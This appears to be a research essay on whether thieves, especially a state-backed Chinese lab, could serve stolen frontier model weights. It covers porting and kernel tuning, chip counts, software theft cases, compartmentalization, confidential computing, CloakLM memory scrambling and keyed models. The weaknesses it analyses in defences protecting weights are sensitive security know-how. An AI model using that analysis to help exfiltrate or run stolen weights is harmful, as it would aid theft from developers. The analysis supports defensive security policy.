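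Custom kernels can save time within each chip by combining several steps of a layer. A general-purpose library tends to run these steps as separate small programs, each of which writes its result to memory for the next one to read. However, engineers often write a custom kernel for one exact set of dimensions. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that a kernel in Nvidia's own serving engine assumed a width of 4,096. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a width of 7,168, and for over a week the engine's default settings produced corrupted output.

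### How much tuning gains

In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), the developers of SGLang, an open serving engine, measured how much these techniques helped when running DeepSeek-V3 on 96 Nvidia H100 chips. Their baseline split the model's matrices across groups of 16 chips. For the tuned setup, they spread the experts over 72 chips and tested generation separately from prompt reading. Each server then generated 22,282 tokens per second, 5.2 times as many as the baseline, and read prompts up to 3.3 times as fast. The developers attribute most of the gain in generation to batches four times as large.

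The plain setup already used a mature engine with batching, so a thief's first port would probably be further behind. DeepSeek V4's launch on AMD chips in April 2026 is a better guide. Shan and colleagues found only one working recipe on the first day, which gave each user one or two tokens per second. By day 26, AMD's engineers had raised throughput more than a hundredfold, almost entirely by replacing general-purpose code with specialized kernels. Another AMD engine could at first handle only one request at a time because its code had a single slot for stored context.

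So a port that works but costs 100 times too much per token is a realistic starting point, and a specialist team can remove most of the excess within a month. AI 2027 gives the Chinese laboratory about a month, and this evidence supports that figure. But AMD's engineers knew their own chips thoroughly, and they had a published design and working versions on Nvidia chips to compare with. In June they still couldn't spread V4 Pro across several servers, a technique that produced much of the gain on Nvidia's chips.

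Shan and colleagues estimate that tuning V4 across all the chips and engines they tested took thousands of engineering hours, a few years' work for one person. A state-backed laboratory with people who can write kernels could easily spare that many hours. A criminal group would have little reason to try, because it has too few requests to fill a large batch.

Much of the necessary software is also public. The SGLang team used DeepSeek's libraries for sending tokens between chips and balancing load across experts. These would work for a stolen mixture-of-experts model with a similar design, though a new kind of attention would need new kernels.

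### Dependence on particular chips

A chip can multiply quickly only in the number formats its circuits support. DeepSeek trained V3 partly in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and released V4 with most of its weights in FP4, a 4-bit format. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, doesn't support FP4 natively. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the most advanced chip China has in large numbers, doesn't support FP8 either.

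One remedy is to unpack the weights into a larger format. This loses no accuracy, but going from 4 bits to 8 doubles the memory the weights need. AMD's users had to do this with V4 at first. The other remedy is to convert the weights to a supported format of the same size. For the 910C, Huawei converts DeepSeek's FP8 models to INT8, which stores each group of numbers as whole-number multiples of a shared step. If the largest number in a group is 100, the step is about 0.8, so 0.3 rounds to zero. FP8 has finer steps near zero and would keep 0.3 to within about 6%.

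A careful conversion can avoid most of the damage. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that their INT8 version of DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

American developers also use chips that a thief may not have. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns computing power equal to about 5 million H100s, almost 4 million of which comes from its own TPUs. Amazon also has its own chip, Trainium. The difference in chips matters less for the weights than for the software, because weights are ordinary numbers. Google trains the Gemma models on TPUs, for example, and people run them on phones and laptops. But kernels compiled for a TPU will not run on an Ascend chip. Someone who took Google's whole stack would learn every operation and setting, and could get to first run and parity much sooner. They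 would still have to write most of the code for serving at scale.

A developer that already runs its model on several kinds of chip has done part of the work of adapting it to new hardware. Anthropic serves Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia chips, which has caused some bugs but shows that a frontier model need not depend on one kind of chip. A thief who also stole such a developer's code would be more likely to find a version for hardware like their own.

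Huawei's work with DeepSeek's models gives an idea of how long a move to Chinese chips takes. On the day DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only Nvidia's software could run it. By June, Zuo and 45 co-authors from Huawei and the startup SiliconFlow had reported 1,943 tokens per second per Ascend chip, compared with 1,850 per H800 in DeepSeek's figures. The comparison is rough because the Ascend figure is a test result and the H800 figure is an average from a live service. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) later reported a peak of 2,400 tokens per second and listed Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax among the models Huawei serves.

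V4 ran well on Ascend chips from its first day in 2026, and the chips have handled part of DeepSeek's own service ever since. Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, but V4's launch suggests that it has improved a lot. But DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend chips in mind, whereas a stolen American model would be more like R1, which outsiders had to adapt to Huawei's chips. Five months is still probably an overestimate, because Huawei has since built most of the tools, and the work on R1 may have been finished well before the paper came out.

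The links between chips set a limit that no kernel can remove. Zhao and colleagues work it out for DeepSeek-V3 on an ordinary data-centre network that carries 50 gigabytes per second to each chip. Each chip handles 32 tokens at a time. A token is a list of about 7,000 numbers and goes to nine experts, taking one byte per number on the way there and two on the way back. There are 61 layers, and the time doubles because two half-batches take turns. The network therefore needs at least

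$$2 \times 61 \times \frac{3 \times 32 \times 9 \times 7000}{50 \times 10^9} \approx 0.0148 \text{ seconds}$$

per token, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. Nvidia's GB200 racks join 72 chips with links 18 times as fast, which would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 also has fast links, joining 384 chips, so a Chinese laboratory wouldn't be restricted to the ordinary network.

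### One server, a research fleet or a public service

A few high-value tasks, such as finding a flaw in one important program, need only one or two servers. Even a port that costs 85 times as much as DeepSeek's service would produce 10 million tokens for about $440. Generating them at 100 tokens per second would take more than a day, but that delay may not matter.

A fleet of research agents needs far more. The number of chips required is

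$$N = \frac{c\,v}{\tau}$$

where $c$ is the number of copies, $v$ the speed of each in tokens per second and $\tau$ the total number of tokens that one chip generates per second. Zuo and colleagues measured $\tau$ for R1 on Huawei's chips at two speeds. It was 1,943 when each user got about 20 tokens per second, but only 538 when each got about 67, because faster answers require smaller batches. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* shows the same trade-off on Nvidia's H200, where the cost per million tokens rises from $0.81 with about 133 simultaneous requests to $8.57 with about 14.

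The table uses Huawei's figures to estimate how many Ascend 910C chips would be needed to run 200,000 copies of a model, the number of Agent-3 copies in AI 2027. Frontier developers don't publish the size of their models, so the middle column assumes ten times as much computation per token as R1. The last column also assumes that the port is only a fifth as efficient, which is roughly the gap between the plain and tuned setups in LMSYS's test.

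| Speed of each copy | Model like R1 | Ten times the work per token | Ten times the work, untuned port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 2,100 | 21,000 | 103,000 |
| 67 tokens per second | 25,000 | 248,000 | 1.2 million |

These estimates are probably low. They leave out prompt reading, which took about two fifths of DeepSeek's servers. Huawei also ran its tests with contexts of about 4,000 tokens, and research agents work with far longer ones. But agents spend some time waiting for programs to finish, which would reduce the number of chips needed.

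The number of chips a public service needs depends on how much people use it. DeepSeek's service ran on an average of about 1,800 chips in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, although OpenAI also used this for training and research. A thief would have a good reason not to offer a public service, since the developer could send it prompts and recognise its own model.

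### What a Chinese laboratory could run

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate that it runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

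Horinger could therefore run the slower fleet of 200,000 copies on about a fifth of its 910C chips if the port was well tuned, but would need nearly all of them if it wasn't. Even with a well-tuned port, the faster fleet would need more than twice as many 910C chips as the site has. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026, so a government could in principle gather enough for the faster fleet by taking more than a quarter of the total, but if the port was untuned, even all of them would be too few.

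A smaller fleet would still be valuable. With a tuned port of the larger model, running 10,000 copies at the faster speed would need about 12,400 chips, an eighth of Horinger's 910Cs. A public service on OpenAI's scale is not feasible, because all the 910C chips sold by March are equivalent to only about 690,000 H100s.

Running the stolen model would take chips away from other users. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei can't meet demand in China. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026 according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Putting stolen weights on a foreign company's servers would risk discovery, but a government could move ordinary work to those servers and free up domestic chips for the stolen model.

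The shortage should last for several years. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main constraint until about 2028 is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds the weights and stored context. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Serving software that wastes memory is therefore a bigger handicap in China than for an American competitor, who could offset some of the waste by buying more chips.

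## Would a thief take the software as well, and can a developer prevent it?

A thief who can copy a frontier model's weights can usually copy the software too, because it is much smaller. If the code for running a model were 500,000 lines of about 40 characters each, it would take up 20 megabytes. Even if the developer limited outgoing traffic so that a terabyte of weights took 30 days to leave its network, the thief could copy that code out in under a minute.

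Code is also kept in more places than weights. Under RAND's guidelines, even a developer with fairly basic security keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to isolate know-how in the same way, because so many employees need it to do their jobs. A single technique may be written in code, described in an internal document and remembered by the people who developed it. A thief could copy the code, steal the document or get one of those people to describe it.

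A developer may also protect its know-how less strictly than its weights. RAND rates security on five levels, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, while level 2 is meant to stop opportunistic professionals. A thief who could steal the weights from that developer would have little trouble taking the know-how too.

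### What else a thief would find near the weights

How much software the thief gets depends on where they find the weights. A server that answers requests must hold the weights, the model code, the kernels and the settings. Some of the code may be there only in compiled form, which is hard to read but still runs on the same kind of chip. The table gives my guess at what a thief would find in four places.

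| Where the thief gets the weights | Probably there too | Probably elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for finished models | Settings, perhaps the tokenizer | Kernels, serving engine, scaffold |
| A server that answers requests | Model code, kernels, serving engine, settings | Scaffold, documents, the developer's test results |
| A researcher's account | Source code, documents, chat format, test results | Anything that other teams keep to themselves |
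| A chip's memory, read from outside the server's software | Nothing useful | Everything, including the names of the arrays |

The last row is the closest to a theft of the weights alone. *CloakLM* describes attackers in a shared data centre who read a chip's memory through the surrounding hardware, without breaking into the software that runs the model. They get raw bytes, without the records that show which array is at which address. Few thieves could do this, and those who could would probably also look for an easier way to get the code.

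I expect most thieves would get part of the software stack. If a thief had an independent 70% chance of getting each of five parts (model code, tokenizer, configuration, kernels and scaffold), they would get all five 17% of the time and none 0.2% of the time. The 70% is only for illustration, and files on the same server tend to be stolen together, which makes getting all or none more likely than in this example. Stealing the weights with no software at all would still be unusual.

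### What a copied folder lacks

A stolen copy of the code may not run. A large company's serving program may fetch its settings and passwords from internal services, and it may compile only with the company's own build tools. The thief also doesn't get the people who know why a certain setting has a strange value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider large, complex systems inherently harder to steal than compact ideas, and they note that a stolen training method is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to use it.

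However, a thief can do without many of the missing services. Billing, customer accounts and usage records have no effect on the model's answers, so an engineer can remove the code that calls them. Other services matter, such as the component that keeps Kimi K2's tool calls valid on Moonshot's own service. But an engineer can usually learn from the code that calls a missing service what data the service receives and what it should return, which is much more than the weights reveal.

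The model code is the most valuable part of the software because it shows details of the architecture that the weights don't. With a few pages of it, a thief wouldn't have to guess at the architecture, even if the surrounding program never compiled. The thief would still have to write kernels and connect everything, but a well-equipped laboratory knows how to do that.

The copied code may also be older than the weights. This is a smaller problem than having no code, because developers rarely replace a whole architecture between versions. The thief could look for what changed by checking which arrays the old code fails to load.

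### Software that has already got out

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's TPU chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and serving large models. Ding was meanwhile founding an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

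In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

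Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

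One employee, despite being rather careless, collected detailed descriptions of the hardware and software that Google uses to run models at scale. It is unclear whether a rival could have used them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding "never used them". Much of the material concerned chips that only Google makes, so it would have been more useful for designing a similar system than for running a stolen model on other hardware.

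The second case is still mostly allegations. xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleges that Li sold about $7 million of company stock, resigned three days later, and then admitted in writing to stealing secrets about the Grok models and trying to hide it. The law firm Beck Reed Riden describes an FBI criminal investigation into the same allegations.

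xAI also sued OpenAI, which it accused of obtaining its secrets, including source code, through departing employees. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed an early version of that suit in February 2026 and ended it for good in June. Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew Li might have done so. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, Lin explains that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's past work. The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and did not settle whether Li took anything.

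Anthropic published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code by mistake, so nobody had to steal it. On 30 March 2026 the company released version 2.1.88 with a file that let anyone recover the original code. The Hacker News (2026) counted nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines, and quoted Anthropic as saying that this was a packaging error, not a security breach. The company withdrew the release, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies of the code on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

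Claude Code is a scaffold. It runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers, so the accident exposed neither weights nor the code that runs them. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it exposed the agent's architecture, its connections to tools and its logic for carrying out tasks. Nobody can read these from weights, and switching scaffolds has changed some models' scores by more than ten points. Someone who later stole a Claude model would already have one of the scaffolds Anthropic built for it, although an unreleased model might rely on a newer, private one.

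None of these three cases involved weights, and NovelAI's 2022 breach is still the clearest public example of weights and code being stolen together. But public cases are a skewed sample, because they come from accidents, victims who noticed, and prosecutors with enough evidence for a trial. They would not include a state that quietly copied a developer's code.

### Dividing the know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for their report, and the experts agreed that the main defence is compartmentalization, which means giving each person and machine only the part of the secret they need. The table summarises how it is used at each of RAND's levels and lists some of each level's other restrictions.

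| Level | How the developer divides its know-how | Some of what employees give up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it | Very little |
| 3 | Formal compartments have codewords and membership lists, and the developer monitors what passes between them | Personal devices for AI research, removable drives |
| 4 | Encryption separates compartments, and the operating system stops even privileged users from reading across them | AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, remote work from wherever they like |
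| 5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments, and compartments use separate suppliers | All remote work on algorithmic secrets, unrestricted travel |

At level 5 the developer might also need living quarters on site. The isolated buildings can take years to plan and approve, so a company that wanted this protection for a model in 2028 would have to begin well before then. The experts disagreed about whether the stricter measures are worth it, though both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that its costs were high.

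AI research is hard to divide into compartments because researchers often combine ideas from several areas. Compartments also make faults harder to repair. Anthropic traced one of its 2025 faults, which produced strange answers, through the sampling step to a compiler bug. If the sampling code and the compiler had been in separate compartments, nobody could have traced the fault all the way without special permission.

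Dividing the software into compartments also protects it less well from a thief who breaks into a server than from one on the staff. Each employee can know only one part of the software, but a server needs all of it to answer a request. One of RAND's level 3 measures reduces this exposure by bringing the secret parts together only when a job needs them, though a thief who controlled the server at that moment could still take them all.

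Secrets can also pass between compartments without deliberate theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal one team's work to another. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short enough to pass on in conversation. The workshop's participants said that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

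Some listening may be deliberate. According to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, prosecutors allege that a former product engineer hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive meeting room.

Compartmentalization seems most useful for limiting a thief to part of the stack. An insider with access to one compartment might take the kernels but never see the scaffold. Compartmentalization protects the basic architecture much less, because the architecture is compact and many engineers need to know it.

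### Secret designs and secret keys

A developer could instead try to make stolen weights useless even to a thief who has the software. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the system. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. An army that loses equipment, or whose soldiers reveal how it works, can replace a key in minutes, but replacing every cipher machine takes years.

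An unusual software stack fails this test. Its protection depends on outsiders not knowing the design, and a single former employee can end it for every model that uses the design by describing it to someone else. The developer can't then change the architecture as it would change a key, because the weights work only with the operations they were trained on. It would have to retrain much or all of the model.

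The difference in strength is enormous. Twenty unknown yes-or-no choices in an architecture give only about a million combinations. A standard 128-bit key has

$$2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Partial success doesn't help either. An engineer who corrects one wrong guess about an architecture often sees the model's predictions improve, but with a good cipher, a key that is wrong in one bit produces the same nonsense as a key that is wrong in half of them.

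A secret design can still delay a thief by weeks or months, which matters if the developer's lead is only about six months. A developer that adopted an unusual design because it works better gets this delay without extra effort. I doubt that any developer would choose such a design just to hinder thieves, since its engineers couldn't use open software and new employees would take longer to learn the system. Replacing the names of the arrays with meaningless numbers would be much easier. That would remove some of the best clues in a weight file, but it would only hinder a thief who hadn't also taken the code that loads the file.

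A key can also be stolen, and it's even smaller than the software. A 128-bit key takes up 16 bytes, and anyone who has both the key and the locked weights can use the model. A keyed lock therefore protects the model only if the thief who takes the weights can't reach the key.

### Encrypted weights in protected hardware

Confidential computing uses hardware to control where the decryption key for a model's weights goes. The developer stores the weights encrypted. A chip uses a built-in secret to prove which software it is running, and the developer's system then releases the key to the chip. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that other programs, and even the data centre's operator, are not supposed to be able to read.

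A thief who copied only the stored file could not run the model, even after guessing its architecture correctly, because every number in the file would look random. The same hardware can protect the code that runs inside it. According to *CloakLM*, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips also encrypt data passing between the main processor and the accelerators, and between accelerators in the same protected group.

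The weights are not encrypted in the accelerators' memory, because kernels have to read them too quickly for that. Access rules stop unauthorised programs from reading that memory, but they may not stop someone with physical access to the accelerator. The protected group doesn't include the ordinary networks that connect racks, and one machine without the feature breaks the protection for the whole group. The largest protected group that *CloakLM* mentions is a single Nvidia rack of 72 accelerators. DeepSeek spread each copy of V3 over 144 accelerators when it generated text, so a developer doing the same would have to rearrange its model or send data outside the protected group.

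*CloakLM* puts the added delay at roughly 10% to 20% and says that most models run without this protection. If total output fell in proportion, 100,000 chips would do the work of 83,000 to 91,000. That would be a substantial loss for a developer short of chips, though it might be easier to accept for one unreleased model than for a public service with millions of users.

Hardware also can't protect the weights from everyone who works for the developer, because someone has to decide which software the chips will accept and which machines may receive the key. A spy in that position, or a hacker using that person's account, could be more dangerous than someone who had copied the entire codebase.

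### Scrambling the memory

*CloakLM* proposes a defense against thieves who read a chip's memory or its connections from outside. Serving software normally puts each array in one long block and loads the layers in order, which helps an attacker work out where each layer begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the pieces of each array around the memory. The server keeps a map of the pieces, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills the connection between the processor and the accelerator with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data through it.

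The researchers tested CloakLM on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and two Qwen 3 models (14 billion and 30 billion). Without CloakLM, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model, or 16 layers of Llama, from a memory copy in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. The extra traffic also slowed copying, so 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds.

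CloakLM did not measurably slow answers when it scrambled the memory only occasionally. Each scramble took about 1.5 seconds per chip. Loading a model took an extra 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, which would add about 18 minutes for a terabyte if the rate stayed the same.

These results are promising, but they are not strong evidence of protection against a state. The researchers want rebuilding a model to cost more than training one, but their test lasted eight hours, and a state could spend months. They also simulated the hardware for tapping the connection. In that experiment, they scrambled a small image classifier with two possible answers, and the stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

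CloakLM's method is public and only the random arrangement is secret, which makes it better than a secret design by Kerckhoffs's principle. The server can also change the arrangement at any time. But the pieces are not encrypted, so the protection lacks the mathematical guarantee of a cipher. The researchers say that CloakLM offers no defence if an attacker controls the server's operating system or can read its map of the memory.

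An attacker with that much control could also take the model code, the settings and the kernels, so CloakLM makes it harder to use stolen weights alone but doesn't prevent the theft of weights and software together, which is more likely. In the test, the attacker knew the architecture and had at least one correct answer to check against. An outsider stealing an unreleased model might have neither, so rebuilding the unprotected version might have taken longer than eight hours.

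### Models that need a key

Other researchers have tried to design models so that a copied file gives bad answers without a secret key. The table compares four of these methods from 2020 and 2021. All the tests used small networks that classify images.

| Method | What the key controls | Accuracy without the right key | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | The order of the pixels in each small block of an image | Falls from 94.7% to 25.8% | About 0.8 points of accuracy, and retraining to change the key |
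| DeepLock | Every weight | No better than guessing | Answers take more than twice as long |
| AdvParams | Between 23 and 48 chosen weights | Falls by more than 80% | Very little |
| Keyed chips | The sign of each unit's sum | Falls by 70% to 80% | Specially built chips |

DeepLock is the closest to ordinary encryption. It uses one master key and a standard cipher to produce a different key for each weight. The developer can change the master key without retraining the model, which fits Kerckhoffs's principle well. But the server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a thief with access to that server could find both the weights and the key. DeepLock mainly protects copies stored elsewhere, and a developer could protect those just as well by encrypting the whole file.

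The keyed-chip method avoids unlocking the weights. Each unit of the network has a secret bit $k$, which is 0 or 1, and the chip calculates

$$y = f\left((-1)^k\, w \cdot x\right)$$

where $w$ is the unit's row of weights, $x$ is its input and $f$ is the activation function. When $k$ is 1, the sum changes sign before the next step. The developer trains the model with these changes in place, so the stored weights are correct only for a chip with the right key. A thief could take the weights and all of the software and still get poor answers on other hardware. A frontier developer would need to put the feature into its accelerators, which is realistic only for a company that designs its own, such as Google or Amazon.

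These methods have serious known limits. In tests of three of them, further training restored some or most of the lost accuracy. The DeepLock paper reports no such recovery, but it describes its test too briefly to judge. A state-backed laboratory has the equipment to train models. The tests used small image networks, so they give little idea of whether a locked language model would be harder to restore. Locking might damage a large model so much that further training would cost at least as much as starting again, but nobody has shown this.

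OML, a format proposed in 2024 whose name stands for "open, monetizable and loyal", would let people download a model but require the developer's signed permission for every input. Without that permission, which a thief would be unlikely to get, the model would give useless answers. This rule is hard to enforce on a computer that the developer doesn't control. OML's designers considered protected hardware, code made deliberately hard to understand, and calculations on encrypted numbers. Protected hardware has the limits described above, confusing code offers weaker guarantees, and calculating on encrypted numbers is still far too slow for a large model.

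The first version of OML therefore uses fingerprints, which are secret questions that the owner trains the model to answer in an unusual way. If a suspicious service gives those answers, the owner knows where its model came from. This could expose a criminal group that sold access to a stolen model, but it wouldn't stop a state laboratory that used the model only for its own research, because the owner could never query the model.

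## What does the history of absorbing stolen technology suggest?

Nobody has shown publicly that a government stole a frontier model and got it running. The best evidence on how long that might take comes from older thefts of aircraft, computers, centrifuges and ordinary software. Some of those thieves had a working copy within weeks, while others took years or never managed it.

### Skill that nobody has written down

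In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at much higher pressure than earlier ones. It was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and measuring equipment. In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that wanted one and interviewed their scientists. He then interviewed scientists at five laboratories in North America.

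Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

In a Physics Today *Q&A*, Collins explained one cause of these failures. A TEA laser needs a very short electrical pulse, because a longer one lets an arc form in the gas. The circuit diagram didn't show that the length of the wires mattered, so someone working from it would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a wire up to the top electrode. That wire was so long that its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working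 laser would have known to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

Even the experts didn't always know which details were important. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to follow them very precisely. It couldn't, and Collins puts the loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

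This is called tacit knowledge, which people have but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. It is hard to pass on through intermediaries. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed. An engineer who has run the stolen model would therefore be much more useful to the thief than a spy who has only copied documents about it.

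The laser builders, however, had only descriptions to work from. A thief who has the model code has something closer to the laser itself, because a program must specify every operation exactly for a computer to run it. Tacit knowledge should be a bigger obstacle for a thief who has only the weights, and for anyone who has to tune the software for different chips. Collins acknowledges that the TEA laser was probably an unusually good illustration of the argument, so the study doesn't show how common such trouble is.

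### Having enough knowledge to use what was taken

Some laboratories needed fewer visits than others because they already knew more about lasers. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal call this advantage absorptive capacity, which they define as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They suggest that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. They also point to earlier findings that firms with their own research programmes make better use of outside information.

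A laboratory that trains and serves its own large models has a great deal of capacity to absorb a stolen one, while a criminal group has almost none and could gain only some by hiring people.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying a weapon takes far more knowledge than it used to. They describe how quickly countries could copy each other a century ago. In 1905 Japan's navy relied mostly on British-built warships. By 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were larger and faster than their British counterparts. Companies could also move easily between industries, because cars, sewing machines and early aircraft needed similar tools and skills. Rolls-Royce started making aircraft engines and was delivering a good one within a year.

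Modern weapons have far more parts. Gilli and Gilli count hundreds of components in a combat aircraft of the 1930s and 300,000 in one of the 2010s. Every added part can interfere with those already there. A machine with $n$ parts has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs of parts, which is about 45,000 pairs for 300 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers still have to find the ones that do. The parts also have to be more precise. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

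According to Gilli and Gilli, a country that steals a design therefore needs factories and test equipment made specially for advanced weapons, which its civilian industries can't supply. It also needs the tacit knowledge of the people who built the original. Gilli and Gilli quote a remark by the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

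A Soviet theft illustrates the first problem. The Soviet Union obtained information on how to make the US Navy's quiet submarine propellers, with help from a spy ring led by John Walker, a navy officer. It couldn't use the information until it bought more accurate milling machines in the early 1980s. The machines came from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, with controllers from Kongsberg in Norway, and the sale breached Western export controls. Similarly, a thief without suitable chips to run a stolen AI model could buy them, in breach of export controls if necessary.

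Other scholars disagree about how far the argument goes. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated it in *Correspondence*, in the same journal that had published it. Michael Horowitz had already warned that military technology might become more "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. Emily Goldman and Richard Andres had argued that countries could imitate computer and software capabilities faster than industrial ones, because the former need less capital and no huge industrial base. Gilli and Gilli reject both views, citing them as examples of the conventional wisdom.

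Official American assessments also suggest that an imitator can gain a lot without matching the best. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) describes China's military strategy as "absorptive", with most technical effort going into inventions from elsewhere. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023) finds that China makes a variety of good modern weapons, which increasingly let it challenge the balance of power in the Asia-Pacific. Even if Gilli and Gilli are right that China struggled to copy the F-22, America's leading stealth fighter, a less capable fighter can still affect what China's neighbours are willing to do.

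The two sides also mean different things when they discuss software. Gilli and Gilli argue that software makes weapons hard to copy, citing the F-35 fighter, which has 5.6 million lines of code and can be grounded by a small error. Writing such a program from scratch is very hard, but a thief who takes the finished program only needs a machine that can run it.

By Gilli and Gilli's standards, AI looks more like early twentieth-century industry than modern weaponry, because the chips, programming libraries and skills that a laboratory uses to serve its own models also work for other people's models. Car factories' tools were once useful for making aircraft engines in much the same way. A ported model can also tolerate mistakes that would ruin a stealth aircraft. For example, Mixtral still wrote sensible text when a mistake made its experts contribute too little.

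### A bomber, a computer and a centrifuge

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan, and the Soviet Union kept them. Stalin ordered a copy the following year. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one aircraft apart, used another for flight tests and kept the third whole for reference. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947. The Soviet air force had large numbers from 1949.

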